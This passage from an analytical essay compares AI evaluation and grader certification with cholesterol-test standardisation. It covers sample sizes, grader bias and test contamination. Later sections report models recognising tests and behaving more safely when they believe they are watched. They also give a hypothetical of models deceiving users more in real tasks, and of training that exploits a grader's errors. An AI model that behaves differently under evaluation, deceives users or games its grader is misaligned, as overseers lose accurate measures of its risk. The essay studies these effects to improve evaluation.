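Suppose a grader gives each output a pass or a fail and disagrees with the reference on 10% of outputs. If it wrongly passes 6.5% and wrongly fails 3.5%, its pass rate is 3 percentage points too high. To find this bias, a tester counts +1 for each wrong pass, −1 for each wrong fail and 0 for each agreement, and takes the average. The variance of these counts is about 0.10, the share of disagreements. For a 90% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

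(1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 1,170 paired outputs

Forty outputs, the number of specimens in a manufacturer's cholesterol test, would be too few. The tester would expect four disagreements, and the standard error of the estimated bias would be 5 points, so the comparison would detect the 3-point bias only about 9% of the time.

Pass-or-fail grading is a crude measurement because a wrong grade is off by the whole scale, whereas a cholesterol result is typically off by a few percent. The differences between an evaluator's grades and the reference grades have a standard deviation of about 32 points. The number of outputs needed to detect a bias is proportional to the disagreement rate and inversely proportional to the square of the bias.

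| Disagreement with the reference | Outputs needed to detect a 5-point bias | 3-point bias | 1-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 210 | 580 | 5,250 |
| 10% | 420 | 1,170 | 10,510 |
| 20% | 840 | 2,330 | 21,010 |

A disagreement rate of 10% is realistic, since both judges in *SciIntBench* had rates close to it. The human audit there covered 1,000 responses, enough to measure the bias of a grader with that disagreement rate to within about 2 percentage points.

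Deciding which side of a limit a grader is on takes many more outputs. To tell a bias of 4 points from one of 3, with the same power and a 5% risk of wrongly failing a grader whose bias is exactly 3, the tester would need about 8,600 outputs, compared with 77 measurements in the cholesterol example. These numbers assume independent errors. If the outputs came in groups of 10 answers to the same question, and errors within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the tester would need about 2,220 outputs instead of 1,170.

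A finer scale reduces the number of outputs needed to detect bias. If a grader scored outputs from 0 to 100, and the differences between its scores and the reference's had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 117 outputs would be enough to detect a 3-point bias.

The chain needs a middle level because few developers would pay for expert grading every time they changed a grader. If three experts each spent 10 minutes on every output, grading 1,170 outputs would take 585 hours of expert time. Once experts had checked the frozen reference, it could grade the next thousand outputs at little cost.

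### A grader's bias depends on the model

Unlike Abell–Kendall's offset, a grader's bias can vary widely from one model to the next, even if the grader never changes. For example, a grader might pass 95% of the outputs that experts would pass and also 20% of those that experts would fail.

| Outputs that experts pass | Outputs that the grader passes | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 points |
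| 80% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 72.5% | +2.5 points |
| 30% | 42.5% | +12.5 points |

If the tester certified this grader on outputs of which experts passed 80%, the grader would appear unbiased, but it would then overstate a poor model's pass rate by more than 12 points. Certification would need quotas for good and bad outputs, as the CDC's protocol had for low and high specimens, and separate limits for wrong passes and wrong fails.

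Publishing the two rates may be better than a simple certificate, because users could then correct the scores themselves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a set of outputs that people have labeled. For the grader in the table, the correction is

Corrected pass rate = (grader's pass rate − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

The correction changes a pass rate of 42.5% to the correct 30%. The paper also finds that, for a fixed number of human labels, correcting a large set of AI grades sometimes gives a more precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

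The correction fails if the two rates change from one model to the next. A model that writes more persuasive wrong answers would raise the 20%, and its users would not know unless someone labeled that model's outputs too. *SciIntBench* suggests this could happen, because the judges' agreement with people varied with how the request was phrased and was lowest for requests whose purpose was hidden.

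### No pure sample of reasoning

Cholesterol is a single molecule that chemists can buy pure and weigh, whereas "reasoning" and "harmfulness" have no pure sample. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that existing tests often fail to capture abstract ideas such as deception accurately. Governments also have not agreed on what to test. The open questions that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists for its international partners include how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

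Chemists define LDL cholesterol by the procedure that separates it. AI evaluators could similarly define a score as the result of one test, run and graded in one way, so that different organizations could reproduce it. But a score defined this way can't support a claim about reasoning in general, and LDL cholesterol has been much harder to standardize than total cholesterol.

Defining a quantity by procedure also makes it tempting to choose whatever is easiest to grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation favors qualities machines can score over those people care about. Harmfulness poses a more basic problem, because experts may disagree about values as well as facts. A majority vote would produce a reference value, but it would give the minority no reason to accept that value as true.

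### Outcomes arrive too late

Studies had linked cholesterol levels to deaths, so chemists could judge how much measurement bias mattered to patients. Few AI scores have been linked to real-world outcomes in this way. Without such a link, an AI evaluator can report that two graders differ by 3 points but can't argue from outcomes that 3 points is too much.

This objection is weaker for tests that measure something close to the outcome. If a company wants working programs, it doesn't need a long study to justify a test that counts working programs. The objection is strongest for safety tests, which are meant to predict rare and serious harm from behavior in artificial settings.

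The gap is hard to close because AI developers replace their models within months. By the time anyone had linked a score to real harm, the model would be out of date, and the link would help only if the same score meant the same risk in its successor. The cholestyramine trial followed its patients for 7.4 years, but its findings still applied when it ended because human arteries still worked the same way.

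### Test questions do not keep

Frozen serum lasts for years, and measuring it doesn't change the next patient's blood. But once an AI test question is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and later models will then score too high. The governments' guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private. Even a private test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score near 100%.

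AI evaluators would have to replace their questions regularly, and each replacement could shift the scale. The CDC's network measured old and new control serum side by side. Doing the same with questions would mislead an AI evaluator if the models in the comparison had trained on the old ones, because their inflated scores on the old set would make the new set look harder than it was. A stored model that predates the old questions would avoid this, provided it was capable enough to get a useful score on both sets.

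Leaks do less damage to grader certification because testers can compare a grader with the reference on any outputs, including new ones. In this respect, the cholesterol comparison fits graders better than it fits whole tests.

### Models may recognize a test

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found in December 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

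If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the effect resembles the matrix effects of processed serum. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of test runs and 4% of real tasks. Every organization that copied the reference test correctly would get the same 1%, and all of them would underestimate how often the model deceives users in real tasks.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. This is close to what chemists mean by commutability, although it is a property of the model as well as the test. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a grader linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no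 estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, while adding it reduced such behavior. If this holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

A test can also change a model's behavior when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) tested one model in text adventure games whose software recorded the true state of the game. The model's measured honesty depended on choices such as how the game framed the task, how it displayed the remaining budget and which outcomes the testers allowed for. These effects resemble a matrix effect more closely than a reaction to being watched does, because they come from the test material.

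The AI counterpart of fresh patient serum is test material that looks like real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell real coding sessions from runs in AISI's test software, and the models did little better than chance. This is encouraging, but the test runs used standard coding tasks. The result therefore shows only that the models couldn't reliably detect a test from the software itself. They might still detect one from a scenario designed to elicit sabotage. Souly and colleagues accept that test awareness complicates their results.

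To check for the effect directly, evaluators would have to grade real use with the same reference grader and compare the two rates. Privacy and sample size would both limit this. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 1,170 tasks has an 89% chance of containing no example.

### One reference, one target

A single reference could entrench its own errors. If the reference grader scores confident answers higher, every other grader will have to do the same to be certified. Tempest-Walters has a small version of this problem, because a gap in the guideline the judge relies on can distort both of its scores at once. A single reference would also give developers one target to optimize for.

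The Abell–Kendall method's offset did patients little harm, because laboratories needed a common scale more than they needed a small gain in accuracy. By the same reasoning, an AI reference evaluator with a known flaw could be better than dozens of graders with unknown flaws.

The reply depends on three conditions that cholesterol testing met. Chemists had measured the offset with a more exact method, the offset hardly varied between patients, and the cut-offs already included it. For AI, the more exact method is expert judgement, but there may be work that experts can no longer assess. The bias can also vary between models, and few AI scores have outcome-based cut-offs that could account for it.

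Blood also doesn't adapt to the test. Developers can train a model to score well with a grader, and the training will exploit the grader's errors. If experts pass 70% of a model's outputs, the grader that passes 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones gives the model a score of 72.5%. If training taught the model to write bad outputs that the grader passes half the time, it would score 81.5% without being any better. Training against the reference would have increased the offset from 2.5 points to 11.5.

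Keeping the reference grader secret would slow this down, but developers of other graders have to compare their products with it, and each comparison reveals something about what it scores highly. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the procedure, as the CDC did, and withhold the questions and outputs used for certification. Whoever maintains the reference grader would also have to compare it with experts much more often than the CDC needed to compare Abell–Kendall with mass spectrometry. The cholesterol offset hardly changed in two decades, but a grader's could change with the next major model, and checking would take another 585 hours of experts' time.
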